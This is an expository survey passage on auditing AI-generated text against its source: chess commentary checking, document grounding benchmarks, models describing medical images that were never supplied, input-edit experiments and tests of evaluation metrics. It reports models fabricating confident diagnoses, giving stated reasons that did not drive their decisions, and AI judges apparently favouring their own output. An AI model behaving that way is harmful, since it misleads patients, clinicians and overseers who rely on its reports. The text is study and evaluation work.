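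Evaluations of chess commentary at first rated whole comments rather than checking single claims. Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, had five experienced amateur players rate 250 comments on 50 moves. For each move, the players saw one human comment from an online chess forum and four machine-written ones in random order. They rated correctness, fluency and three other qualities, and the study rescaled every rating to run from 0 to 1. The table shows the human comments and two of the four machine sources. GAC is a small neural network from 2018, trained on comments from the same forum.

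| Source | Correctness | Fluency | Completeness | Words per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human forum users | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 15.6 |
| GAC | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.15 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 27.1 |

When the players marked a comment by GPT-4o as incorrect, they also gave one or more reasons. The two most common, at 46% each, were that the comment mentioned illegal moves or pieces that weren't there, and that it misjudged an immediate tactical advantage.

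The difference between the fluency and correctness scores is hard to interpret because the players rated correctness on a three-point scale and fluency on a five-point scale. Rescaling lines up only the ends of the two scales. A comment with one small mistake might get the middle of three points, which becomes 0.5, while a comment with one awkward phrase might get four points out of five, which becomes 0.75. Subtracting the rescaled scores gives a gap of 0.48 for GPT-4o and zero for the human commentators, but that zero is not evidence that the humans were exactly as accurate as they were fluent.

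The players also agreed less about fluency than about correctness. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.23 for fluency and 0.54 for correctness.

Comparing GPT-4o with the forum users on each scale separately avoids the question of how the two scales line up. GPT-4o scored 0.22 higher than the forum users on fluency and 0.26 lower on correctness. The forum users did not set a high standard for fluency, since their comments often contained grammatical mistakes and informal language.

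### ACT-Eval

An average rating doesn't show which statement was wrong, so Hebbar and colleagues built a claim-by-claim audit for chess, called ACT-Eval. It covers 325 position-move pairs. Of these, 75 come from a classic textbook and 50 from annotated games of the 2026 Candidates tournaments, which decide who challenges for the world titles. The other 200 come from 100 positions in which a program that predicts human play expected a mistake, with each position paired once with the best move and once with the predicted mistake.

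A language model turned the published annotations for the 125 positions from the textbook and the tournaments into lists of key points, which human experts then reviewed. Recall is measured against these lists.

The models under test received the chess position, encoded as a line of text, and the move, with instructions to explain the move to an intermediate player. GPT-5.4 then acted as an AI judge, a language model that scores another model's text. It split each comment into claims and sub-claims and checked them with more than 15 chess tools. With these tools, the judge could look up which piece stands on a square, which squares it attacks, whether a move is legal and what position a sequence of moves leads to. It could also use Stockfish, a chess engine much stronger than any human player, to evaluate a move.

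A claim passes only if all its sub-claims are true and any relation it states between them holds. For example, the comment about the queen's move to e4 counts as one claim, so it fails as a whole.

The rules are otherwise lenient. The judge may reject a claim only when a tool's output contradicts it. A comment that a piece "threatens" a capture passes if the capture is legal, even if it would achieve nothing. The judge reads informal phrases as an annotator would plausibly have meant them, so "White can't castle" may mean that castling loses.

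These are the results for comments that the models wrote without any tools of their own:

| Model | Sub-claim error rate | Factual precision | Recall of expert points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.0% | 74.2% | 58.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 55.3% | 45.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 53.9% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7% | 40.5% | 30.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 44.1% | 24.7% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.5% | 22.0% | 13.9% |

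Access to the chess tools while writing lowered the error rate of every model that had it. The figures describe models from the first half of 2026 or earlier.

The two Qwen models ran with their step-by-step reasoning switched off, which probably hurt their performance. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B used up its allowance of 2,048 tokens in 46 of 50 trial positions before it had written any comment. In one trial, Qwen3-32B used the whole allowance trying to work out which pieces stood on a single row.

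GPT-5.4's precision is lower than its sub-claim error rate of 22% might suggest, because one false part makes the whole claim count as wrong. If each sub-claim has a 78% chance of being true, independently of the others, a claim with two parts is correct 61% of the time and one with three parts 47% of the time. Nearly half of the claims in GPT-5.4's comments therefore contain an error.

#### Which errors the models make

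The weaker models often put pieces on the wrong squares, named the wrong attacker and proposed illegal moves. The strongest models mostly avoided such errors. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 went wrong in longer variations (sequences of possible future moves). These looked plausible, but after several moves they no longer fitted the position.

The difference makes sense because the input gives the current position of every piece, so a model that misplaces a bishop has misread it. To describe the position four moves later, the model has to work it out from the input. Chess annotators also often write long variations, so a model that matches their style may write them whether or not it can keep track of the pieces.

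#### What the comments leave out

No model without tools covered more than 58.2% of the expert points, but each model missed different points. If we take the best comment on each position from any model, with or without tools, recall rises to 83.1%. At least one comment covered an expert point in all but 4 of the 125 positions.

Recall has limits too. One annotator supplies the key points for each position, so a comment gets no credit for a different but sound plan. Every point also has the same weight, although some will matter far more than others to a beginner.

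#### How far to trust the checker

Four players with ratings between 1800 and 2200 on the chess site Lichess checked 50 of the claims without seeing the judge's verdicts. Each player agreed with the judge on 69% to 83% of the claims, and each pair of players agreed on 73% to 91%, so the judge did only a little worse than another player would have.

But the players agreed with the judge much more often when the judge had rejected a claim (83% to 94% of 35 claims) than when the judge had accepted one (14% to 57%). The judge's rejections are therefore usually correct, but some of the accepted claims may also be wrong.

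The true error rates could therefore be well above those in the table, but it is hard to tell by how much. The sample included only 15 accepted claims, and the study counted a player's verdict of "mostly correct" as a rejection, to match the judge's strict rule. Hebbar and colleagues don't treat their rates as minimums, because the judge sometimes rejects valid claims.

Much of the judge's ability to find errors comes from its tools. Of the 29 claims that all four players had confidently called incorrect, the judge wrongly accepted 21% with tools and 48% without them. An ordinary AI judge, which scores a whole comment at once, could barely tell correct comments from incorrect ones by the same model.

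The choice of judge affected the measured error rates even for comments written with tools. When the researchers repeated the audit of three models' comments with Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge, the error rate for GPT-5.4's comments rose from 9.5% to 12.8%, while the rate for Gemini's own comments fell from 7.5% to 3.2%. The ranking of the three models stayed the same.

This could be favoritism, or Gemini could be better at chess. Hebbar and colleagues found cases in which GPT-5.4 had misread correct output from a tool. In one case, the claim was that White could not prevent a knight from reaching b4. GPT-5.4 tried several replies for White, and the knight could still reach b4. This result supports the claim, but GPT-5.4 marked it false. Gemini found that the one sensible way to stop the knight badly damaged White's position, and accepted the claim.

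The recall figures are probably too low. On a sample of 25 comments, the judge credited 33% of the expert points on average, while two players credited 41% and 47%. The judge's scores correlated with the players' at 0.73 and 0.75, and the two players' scores correlated with each other at 0.84. Comparisons between models are therefore more reliable than the absolute percentages. The players also considered the list of key points complete for 92% and 88% of the positions.

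### Documents as the case record

FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google, uses AI judges to check a model's claims against a document, because no program can settle such claims the way it can settle claims about a chessboard. The model receives a document of up to 32,000 tokens from a field such as law, medicine or finance. It also receives a request such as "What did the first circuit conclude?" and an instruction to use only the document.

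*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version, in which judging has two stages. The judges decide whether the document supports every claim in the response that needs support, and a single unsupported claim fails the response. They also decide whether the response addresses the request, because otherwise a model could do well by writing almost nothing. In one example, the request is to explain why a company's revenue fell. The response "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" agrees with the document but fails because it gives no reasons.

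In December 2025, the scores of 15 models ranged from 29.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 74.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The most recent leading score is GPT-5.2's 76.17%, listed on March 25, 2026 in The Aggregate Digest's newsletter, *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). Newer models do not reliably score higher. Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0%, below Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.1 scored 50.0%, compared with 69.6% for GPT-5.

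These percentages count whole responses, so they are not comparable with ACT-Eval's rates for single claims. Even if each claim in a 20-claim response has a 98.5% chance of having support, the response passes only about 74% of the time.

The judges' own accuracy is a bigger problem. Cheng and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 as judges by comparing candidates with human ratings of 320 responses. The humans accepted about 79% of the responses, so a judge that accepted everything would have agreed with them about 79% of the time, more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash (76%) or GPT-5 (72%) did.

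Such a judge would never catch an error, and Cheng and colleagues chose a judge by a measure that takes this into account. The published figures imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 33 of the 68 responses that the humans had rejected, and GPT-5 caught 46. They also imply that the humans had accepted more than half of the responses each judge rejected. A score of 74% is therefore a poor estimate of the share of responses that a careful reader would find fully supported.

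The two models used as judges were also tested, and they ranked second and third. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that models tend to favor their own output, and use two judges to reduce the effect. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on training language models, uses the same benchmark with three different judges. Its results are not directly comparable with the leaderboard's because it counts a response as addressing the request if any one of its judges rates it that way.

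A companion test in the FACTS suite uses images. People listed facts about each image and marked the essential ones. To pass, a response must cover the essential facts and contradict nothing in the list, the image or common knowledge. One model's description of a mural of the alphabet covered all four essential facts but failed because it gave the wrong color and position for the artist's name.

Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the coverage check on 67.7% of the questions and the contradiction check on 58.8%. GPT-5 did worse on coverage, at 59.9%, but better on contradiction, at 64.7%. The shares of questions on which they passed both checks were similar, at 46.9% for Gemini and 44.1% for GPT-5. A single accuracy figure would not show that Gemini tends to say too much and GPT-5 too little.

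*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) found a similar separation when it tested 35 models on finding facts that were in a document and on not inventing facts that weren't. GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B both scored about 91% on finding facts, but one of them invented facts far more often. Llama models in general were good at finding facts but also invented them frequently. Training a model to read documents better may therefore not be enough to stop it from adding to them.

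### Fluency and factual error in answers about papers

Few audits record both how a text reads and whether it is true. *Confabulations from ACL Publications (CAP)* (Sinha, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset that records both for answers about scientific papers. It draws on 293 award-winning papers about language technology. Annotators working in nine languages wrote 100 questions per language, and 16 freely available models answered them. Each annotator labeled the answers to their own questions, once for factual errors and once for fluency. The dataset has more than 7,000 labeled answers.

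Sinha and colleagues define a hallucination as an answer that is fluent but false. How the labels for fluency and correctness combined varied by language. In English, Spanish, French, Hindi and Bengali, the models mainly had trouble getting the facts right, while in Gujarati and Telugu they mainly had trouble writing acceptable sentences. Most of the Italian answers were both fluent and correct, and the Malayalam answers were spread over all four combinations of the two labels. The questions and most of the models also differed between languages, so these differences can't be attributed to language alone.

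Language models therefore do not inevitably produce fluent errors. A model needs enough training text in a language to learn its conventions, and it may not have had enough in languages with little text on the web.

In an analysis of 877 items, questions that asked for a quantity also involved a hallucination more often than yes-or-no questions (76% compared with 35%). We would expect this if the models were often guessing, because a guess at a yes-or-no question has an even chance of being right, while a guess at a number will usually be wrong, although it can look just as convincing. The number of citations a paper had received made no significant difference to the rate of hallucination. This is a little surprising, since models usually recall well-documented facts better, but all the papers had won awards, and a much-cited paper can still contain details that nobody else repeats.

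In CAP, the case record differed from the model's input. The annotators could check an answer against the full paper, but the models received only the title, an author's name, the question and sometimes the abstract. If a question concerned a detail further on in the paper, a model could answer only from memory or by guessing. The dataset therefore shows how models write when they lack the facts, but it provides little evidence about whether they would misreport a paper they had been given. Most of the models were also small and are now old.

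Sinha and colleagues also tried six automatic hallucination detectors on the answers. Each detector received a score from 0 to 1 that combined its performance on hallucinated and other answers. None scored above 0.46 overall, which is no better than chance. Restricting the test to fluent answers raised the best score to only 0.53, so awkward language was not the main obstacle.

### Lucky matches and empty sentences

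An audit compares a finished text with the case record, so it can show that the two match but not whether the model used the record to write the text. A response in the FACTS Grounding benchmark, for example, can pass even if the model wrote it from memory.

A good choice of cases can reduce this problem. Besides checking claims, ACT-Eval records whether each comment calls the move good or bad. Of the 265 moves scored this way, 224 were sound, so a commentator who never criticized a move would be right 84.5% of the time. Hebbar and colleagues therefore score how well the comments identify the 41 bad moves, and a commentator who never criticizes any gets zero.

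Without tools, GPT-5.4 criticized 39 moves, but only 5 of them were bad, and picking 39 moves at random would have found about 6. Claude Opus 4.7 criticized 40, of which about 9 were bad. The exact numbers are uncertain because there were so few bad moves, but both models criticized about the right number of moves and mostly chose the wrong ones. They may have ignored the position, but a model that analyzed the position carefully and miscalculated would produce the same result. Distinguishing these explanations requires changing the position and checking whether the comment changes.

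Audits also tend to pass over sentences that would fit any case. In Kim and colleagues' study, one of GAC's comments was "Black moves his queen to a safe square." Comments like this may be why GAC had the highest correctness score of the five sources and the lowest completeness score. ACT-Eval removes much of this material before it checks anything. Its instructions for splitting a comment exclude general chess wisdom and remarks such as "creates pressure", because no tool can test them. This is reasonable for counting false statements, but it means that such remarks don't lower a comment's precision.

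Coverage scores catch padding only when it replaces something important. FACTS Grounding rejects a response that is vague throughout, but not one that answers the request and then adds several empty sentences. Hebbar and colleagues point out that recall in ACT-Eval has the same gap, since a comment can include all the expert points and surround them with generic remarks without lowering its score.

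## Experiments that remove, replace or edit the input

Researchers test whether a model's text depends on the case, a question that audits leave open, by changing the input and checking whether the output changes. If a radiology report stays the same when they remove the scan, replace it with another patient's or edit the finding in question, the model did not base the report on the scan.

### Removal, swap and minimal edit

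In a removal test, the model gets the same request without the case. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares *M*(*x*, *q*) with *M*(∅, *q*), where *M* is the model, *x* the image, *q* the question and ∅ a missing image. The run without the image shows what the model can produce from the question and its language prior, but not what it does when it has the image.

Some researchers degrade the image instead of removing it. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026) degrades medical images step by step until a model's answers stop being reliable, then counts how often the model still commits to an answer. The paper cautions that a model that keeps answering at that point isn't necessarily ignoring the image, since some images may still be readable.

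A swap test replaces the case with another real one, such as a different patient's scan. The new input looks normal, so it should not cause unusual behavior, and the model's text should describe the second patient. The test shows whether the text depends on the case as a whole, but not which details it depends on. It is uninformative when the two patients have the same findings, because the text should then stay the same.

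A minimal edit changes one fact in the input and leaves the rest alone. If the model's output changes, that fact affected it. Good edits are hard to make because a record may state the same fact in several places. A model that keeps its original answer after an incomplete edit may have relied on another mention.

### A worked edit test

In an invented example, a court gives judgment on 1 March, the losing side has 30 days to appeal, and it files on 24 March. A model summarizes the case file and writes that the appeal was on time. An experimenter changes the filing date to 4 April and asks for a new summary, which should say that the appeal was late.

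The experimenter does this with 100 such files. The model summarized all the originals correctly. Its output varies a little from run to run, so the experimenter also reruns the originals and tries an edit that shouldn't matter.

| Second run | Correct summary | Summaries that change to "late" |
|---|---|---|
| Same file | In time | 2 of 100 |
| Clerk's name changed | In time | 3 of 100 |
| Filing date moved past the deadline | Late | 60 of 100 |

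The date clearly affects what the model writes, since 60 is far more than 2 or 3. But for the other 40 files, the model's summary still describes a late appeal as in time. The model would have scored perfectly in an audit of the original summaries.

### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested leading models from 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories, from chest X-rays to satellite views, and sent them with no image attached. One question was "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" GPT-5 classified a response as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty.

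On average, the models produced mirages for over 60% of the questions. The University of Virginia's *mirage lesson plan* gives 90.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 86% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 81% for GPT-5.1.

Many of these responses are written the way a professional would write them. When asked to interpret a chest X-ray, GPT-5 wrote a report with the standard headings and reported no acute abnormality. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, it answered kidney and cited the glomeruli, the kidney's filtering units. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle to the same question and described its branching fibers. Gemini 3 Pro gave a count of exactly 98 people in a crowd.

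The invented medical findings were often alarming. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but diseases together outnumbered it, and they included heart attacks and melanoma. This test was harsher than the main one because the prompt falsely included the line "number of image attachments: 1". This could still happen in practice if an upload fails and the software doesn't detect the failure. In Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their findings*, Asadi warns that a model may not flag a few corrupt or missing files in a large batch.

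The rates depend heavily on the prompt. For most models, they rose to between 90% and 100% when the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence. The models detected missing images more often in the companies' own chat interfaces than through the programming interface, but adding the false line about an attachment removed that advantage.

Later studies found similar rates. In June 2026, Miah, Haque and colleagues tested 14 models on 19,004 samples in *Detect Before You Leap* and measured mirage rates of 57.3% to 75.0%. In October 2026, *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* reported rates of 45.0% to 88.2% for ten models given blank or unrelated images. It attributes the problem to ordinary training, which never teaches a model how to respond to such images. The October figures don't cover the closed models that lead the field in late 2026, because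 the researchers also retrained the ten models, which requires access to their weights.

These rates show that models often fail to notice a missing image, but not how much a model relies on an image when it has one.

### Benchmark scores without the images

To get closer to that question, Asadi and colleagues compared accuracy with and without images. Their mirage score is

mirage score = (accuracy without images / accuracy with images) × 100%

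One study tested four models on six benchmarks, three medical and three general. The models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average when the images were missing. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks at the upper end.

The mirage score doesn't correct for lucky guesses. Random guessing gets half of yes-or-no questions right on average. If a model scores 75% with images and guesses at random without them, its mirage score is 67%, even though it can't answer any of the questions from the text.

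The table shows the effect on MedXpertQA-MM, a set of 2,000 expert-level medical questions with five options each. The accuracies are published, and the last two columns are calculated from them. The last column subtracts the expected random-guessing score of 20% from both accuracies before dividing.

| Model | With images | Without images | Mirage score | Score after allowing for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
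| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |

All three models did much better than chance without the images, so the text reveals a good deal about the answers. The images also helped, and they helped Gemini 3 Pro most. It scored 37.9% without them and gained 39.9 points when they were added. On MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images, it scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points. Both results contradict the statement by Asadi and colleagues that accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them for every model and benchmark. The figures may come from different runs, but the claim is at least not robust.

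#### A text-only model that beat radiologists

Asadi and colleagues also trained a model to do as well as possible without images. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5, a small text-only model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice test about chest X-rays. On held-out questions, the model beat every frontier model they compared it with, and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

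This model can't interpret X-rays. It had learned which answers tend to be right in ReXVQA by training on 100,000 questions from the same source, and the radiologists had no such practice. Its score is an input-free baseline, and it shows that outscoring the radiologists on this test is not evidence of skill with X-rays. It doesn't show that the frontier models got their scores in the same way.

#### Why accuracy fell when a model was told to guess

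To find questions that can be answered without the image, benchmark designers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues tested whether this wording matters by having GPT-5.1 answer three benchmarks without images under two prompts. The normal prompt didn't mention that the image was missing. The other said that the image had been removed and told the model to take its best guess. Accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks with the second prompt. On MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions, it was lower in 23 of 30 subjects and higher in 5.

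Their explanation is that a model told to guess reasons cautiously from the question, while a model that assumes it has an image also uses hidden patterns in how the benchmark was written. Naming the benchmark in the prompt was enough to raise Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images, which supports this explanation. But they call the explanation inferential, and the second prompt also differed from the first by asking for a written reason. Whatever the cause, a designer who relies on guessing prompts will miss some of the questions that models can answer without the image.

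#### Adding one input at a time

*MedQA-MM* (2026) measures how much each part of the input adds to models' scores on a medical benchmark. The largest model it lists, Qwen3.5 with 122 billion parameters, got 27.7% of the questions right from the answer options alone. Adding the question text raised this to 54.6%, and adding the image raised it to 65.2%. For the version with 2 billion parameters, adding the image to the text raised the score by only about 3 points. Larger models seem to make better use of images, though even they get more from the text. Another model, with 9 billion parameters, was never given the images and scored 53.75%, more than the 48.0% that the medical model MedGemma 27B scored with them.

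Results were similar on a benchmark in another language. Most models tested in *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) did better without the image than without the text of the question.

### Testing the B-Clean filter

Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean to make benchmarks depend on images again. Each model being compared first answers the benchmark's questions without the images. The filter deletes every question that any model got right, and the models then answer the remaining questions with the images restored. With GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, the filter removed 74.3% of the questions in MedXpertQA-MM, 77.0% in MicroVQA and 75.3% in MMMU-Pro.

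Lucky guesses alone would have removed many of the deleted questions, so it doesn't follow that three quarters of these questions can be answered without an image. With five options, a random guess is wrong 80% of the time, and three independent guesses are all wrong 0.8³ = 51.2% of the time. The filter would therefore delete about 49% of a five-option benchmark even if every question required the image.

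A simple model gives a better estimate. Suppose that at least one of the three models can work out the answer from the text for a share *K* of the questions, and that all three guess at random on the rest. The share that survives the filter is then

(1 − *K*) × 0.512

For MedXpertQA-MM, 25.7% of the questions remained, so *K* is about 50%. The same calculation gives about 55% for MicroVQA and about 41% for MMMU-Pro, which had four options per question in this test. The true shares would be higher if the models tend to guess alike, because lucky guesses would then remove fewer questions. The text still gives away many answers, but the share is probably nearer half than three quarters.

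The accuracies after filtering also need care, because the filter discards much of the evidence that a model used the images. On MicroVQA, accuracies fell from between 61.5% and 68.8% to between 15.4% and 23.2%, which is roughly what guessing would achieve, but the published counts suggest that the models used the images more than these scores imply. Gemini 3 Pro got about 717 questions right with images and 335 without, so it got at least 382 right only when it had the image. Only about 56 of those are in the filtered set. The filter deleted the others because GPT-5.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered them correctly without the image, perhaps by luck.

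The questions left after filtering MMMU-Pro give good evidence that models use images. All three models answered every one of these questions wrongly without the image, but got between 67.1% and 72.8% right with it. Guessing would have given 25%.

Asadi and colleagues do not claim that models never use images, or that all high scores are invalid. They say the filtered scores are only good for comparing the models used for the filtering, since filtering with a different set of models would remove different questions. Filtering changed the models' ranking on two of the three benchmarks.

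### When a written report comes with the image

In practice, a model often gets an image together with text about the same patient. *ModaLens* (2026) tests how much each contributes to a model's answers to yes-or-no questions about X-ray findings, using 3,199 cases from 293 patients. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on questions where the answer is "yes" and its accuracy on those where it is "no", so always giving the same answer scores 50%.

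| What the model received | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Report, image and question | 93.1% | 90.8% |
| Report and question | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Question only | 84.6% | 50.0% |
| Image and question | 77.3% | 47.9% |

Removing the image made little difference. With only the question, the model scored exactly what it would have by always saying "yes". With the image but no report, it scored lower than that.

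ModaLens also swapped the images between patients. Overall, swapping changed the answers more often when the model had no report than when it had one, but the reverse was true for atelectasis and for devices such as tubes. So the image affected the answers, even though the model's accuracy without the report was no better than chance. A swap test alone would have shown this effect but not the poor accuracy.

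### The same report for every patient

In *Radiological Report Generation as Grounded Set Prediction*, Seibold, Jaus and colleagues (2026) compare their system for writing chest X-ray reports with other systems and with three baselines that use no input. The first baseline is a fixed normal report, the second is the most common report in a sample of training data, and the third is a training report chosen at random for each patient. The table gives scores on GREEN, an AI judge that counts clinical errors. Higher scores are better. Each system received one frontal image per patient.

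| Report | OpenI | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|
| Random training report | 0.300 | 0.142 |
| Fixed normal report | 0.615 | 0.160 |
| Most common training report | 0.649 | 0.188 |
| Best system | 0.649 | 0.320 |

On OpenI, only Qwen3.5 beat a report written without looking at the patient. It did so by a small margin, scoring 0.669, and only when the systems received all the available images of each patient. On MIMIC-CXR, the best system clearly beat every baseline.

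A larger share of patients have something wrong in MIMIC-CXR than in OpenI. Only 272 of the 2,346 studies in the MIMIC-CXR test set have no finding in the radiologist's report, and the average is more than four findings per study, so a normal report is usually wrong. OpenI is another name for IU-Xray, the mostly normal collection in Corbière and colleagues' study. Seibold and colleagues' system found nothing to report in 43% of the OpenI studies.

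The result also depends on the metric. On OpenI, MedGemma tied on GREEN with a baseline that always gives the most common report. But on a measure that gives rare findings as much weight as common ones, MedGemma scored 0.190 and the baseline scored 0.040. MedGemma had detected some abnormalities, which the GREEN score did not reflect.

Some models also did worse than the baseline, a fixed normal report. CheXagent-2, a specialist chest X-ray model, scored well below it on OpenI, at 0.407. The model may still have used the images, because one that looks for abnormalities and often reports false ones will score badly when most patients are healthy.

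### Changing vital signs in hospital notes

In *DeVisE*, Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025) took 1,001 notes on patients entering intensive care and changed one detail at a time, such as a heart rate from 89 to 120, to produce 166,731 edited notes. A comparison program checked that each edit had changed only the intended detail, and people reviewed the data. Eight language models then predicted from each note whether the patient would die in hospital and how long they would stay in intensive care.

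The researchers used both the full notes and short templates containing only the vital signs and basic facts such as age. The table shows the results for changed vital signs, averaged over the eight models. A prediction moves in the right direction if, for example, the estimated risk of death rises when a vital sign gets worse.

| Prediction and type of note | Predicted category changed | Moved in the right direction |
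|---|---|---|
| Death, full note | 4.4% | 67.1% |
| Death, template | 21.9% | 87.9% |
| Length of stay, full note | 3.4% | 65.2% |
| Length of stay, template | 29.0% | 81.0% |

It may be reasonable that few predictions from full notes changed category, since one abnormal heart rate shouldn't outweigh pages of other evidence. A sensible doctor would often keep the same prediction. The direction in which predictions moved is more informative than how many changed category. About two thirds of the predictions from full notes moved the right way, where chance would give about half. The models therefore used the vital signs, but rather weakly when they had to find them in a long text.

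A model's predictions can shift in the right direction when the input changes and still be inaccurate. For length of stay, the models chose among four equally common categories and were right 29% of the time with full notes and 26% with templates, compared with 25% for guessing.

The study also changed the patients' gender and ethnicity. These edits had smaller effects on average, but for some models they changed up to 23% of the predicted categories. Where the effects were significant, most models predicted longer stays for Black patients and shorter ones for white patients. This sensitivity to the input is itself a concern because it seems to reflect existing disparities in health care.

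Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues acknowledge that their severity scale treats very low and very high values as equally bad, which is medically crude. All the notes came from one American hospital. The models only chose categories, so the experiment doesn't show whether a written report would have mentioned the changed heart rate.

### Removing the stated reasons for a decision

Editing the input can also test whether a model's stated reasons determined its decision. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) does this for systems that decide whether a patient qualifies for a clinical trial. When a system rejected a patient, the researchers had a language model edit the patient's chart so that the stated reasons no longer applied. If those reasons had determined the decision, the system should now accept the patient.

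The decision changed in only 26.6% to 65.0% of cases, depending on the system. Asking one system to list everything that would have to change raised its rate only from 48.9% to 57.7%.

Some of the edits were faulty, but the faulty ones can't account for the whole result. A second language model screened the edits, and a clinician who checked a sample of those that passed judged about 80% valid. Even if every faulty edit had left the decision unchanged, the weakest system would have changed its decision after at most about 33% of the valid edits, and the strongest after at most about 81%.

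A system may also have rejected the patient for further, sound reasons that it didn't state, which would make its explanation incomplete rather than false. The patient would still have the same practical problem, because resolving every stated obstacle would not be enough to get into the trial. The charts were also synthetic and shorter than real hospital records, and the experiment tested only rejections.

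The paper's own system, VERDICT, avoids the problem by using a language model to translate the trial's rules and the patient's chart into logical statements, and a separate program to derive the decision from them. If the translation is correct, removing the obstacles that this program lists always reverses its decision.

### A planted error in court

The evidence so far suggests that models often pay too little attention to the input, but a court simulation by Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, gives a more favorable picture. Eight models played the judge in 120 real US Supreme Court cases. The researchers changed one procedural fact in one side's arguments, most often what the lower court had decided. The models could open the case record, which still had the correct version. A model that copied from the arguments without checking would repeat the error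 in its ruling.

This happened in 111 of 3,832 rulings, or 2.9%. Three models produced 81 of the 111, a rate of between 5% and 6%, while the rate for the other five was just over 1%. The true rates may be lower, because human annotators checked a sample that included 15 of the apparent errors, and a majority of the annotators confirmed only 5.

A ruling can avoid repeating a false statement without correcting it. With an ordinary prompt, the models pointed out and corrected the false statement in 9% of rulings, compared with 25% when the prompt listed a judge's duties, which included weighing arguments against the record. Claude Opus 5 corrected it much more often than the others, in 53% of rulings with the ordinary prompt and 84% with the longer one.

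Xie and colleagues note as a limitation that these cases are well known, so a model may have remembered what the lower court decided instead of checking the record. One could test this by changing the fact in the record as well. A model that relied on memory would still give the real fact instead of the altered one.

Models could rely less on memory in another part of the study, where they wrote parliamentary reports from witnesses' evidence. The researchers rewrote some of the witnesses' claims to include two invented limitations each, such as a small sample or a restricted time period, which the models couldn't have known from training. The reports cited these claims 1,931 times and left out both limitations in 759 of those cases (39%). That percentage is uncertain because the annotators disagreed widely about what counted as leaving a limitation out. With the ordinary prompt, their individual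 estimates of the rate ranged from 14% to 85%.

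## Tests of metrics and AI judges with known errors

Many of the results so far depend on an automatic measure, such as GREEN for radiology reports or an AI judge for chess comments. Researchers test these measures by planting known errors in correct texts. They make two edited copies of each text, one that says the same thing in different words and one that keeps nearly the same words but changes the meaning. A good measure should lower the score much more for the changed meaning than for the changed wording.

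The test needs both a copy with a planted error and a copy with harmless rewording. Otherwise, a measure could catch every error by rejecting all edited texts, or accept every harmless change by accepting all texts. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) describes a set of 400 test items for radiology metrics, developed with clinicians. To do well, a metric has to detect clinically significant errors in half of the items and tolerate differences that don't matter in the other half.

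### How the metrics score one wrong level

Most radiology metrics use a radiologist's report as the reference. Here is an invented reference sentence with two edited copies:

- Reference: "There is a disc herniation at L4-L5 with narrowing of the canal."
- Wrong level: "There is a disc herniation at L2-L3 with narrowing of the canal."
- Reworded: "The canal is narrow at L4-L5, where a disc has herniated."

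L4-L5 is the disc between the fourth and fifth vertebrae of the lower back, so the second sentence puts the problem in the wrong disc.

BLEU measures the shares of a text's single words and two-, three- and four-word runs that also appear in the reference. The score is the geometric mean of these four shares, with a deduction if the text is shorter than the reference. For the wrong-level sentence, the shares are 11/12, 9/11, 7/10 and 5/9, and their geometric mean is 0.73. The reworded sentence shares no three-word run with the reference, so its basic BLEU score is zero.

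ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The wrong-level sentence shares 11 of its 12 words in this way, while the reworded one shares only "is", "at" and "L4-L5".

BERTScore doesn't require exact matches. It uses a language model to compute an embedding, a list of numbers, for each word in its context. Words with similar uses get similar numbers. BERTScore pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities, so it can match "narrow" with "narrowing". But "L4-L5" and "L2-L3" also occur in nearly identical contexts, and the other 11 words of the wrong-level sentence are the same as in the reference, so that sentence can still score high. According to *EditGRPO* (2025), BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore all treat differences in wording the same as clinically significant errors.

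Clinical metrics try to compare findings instead:

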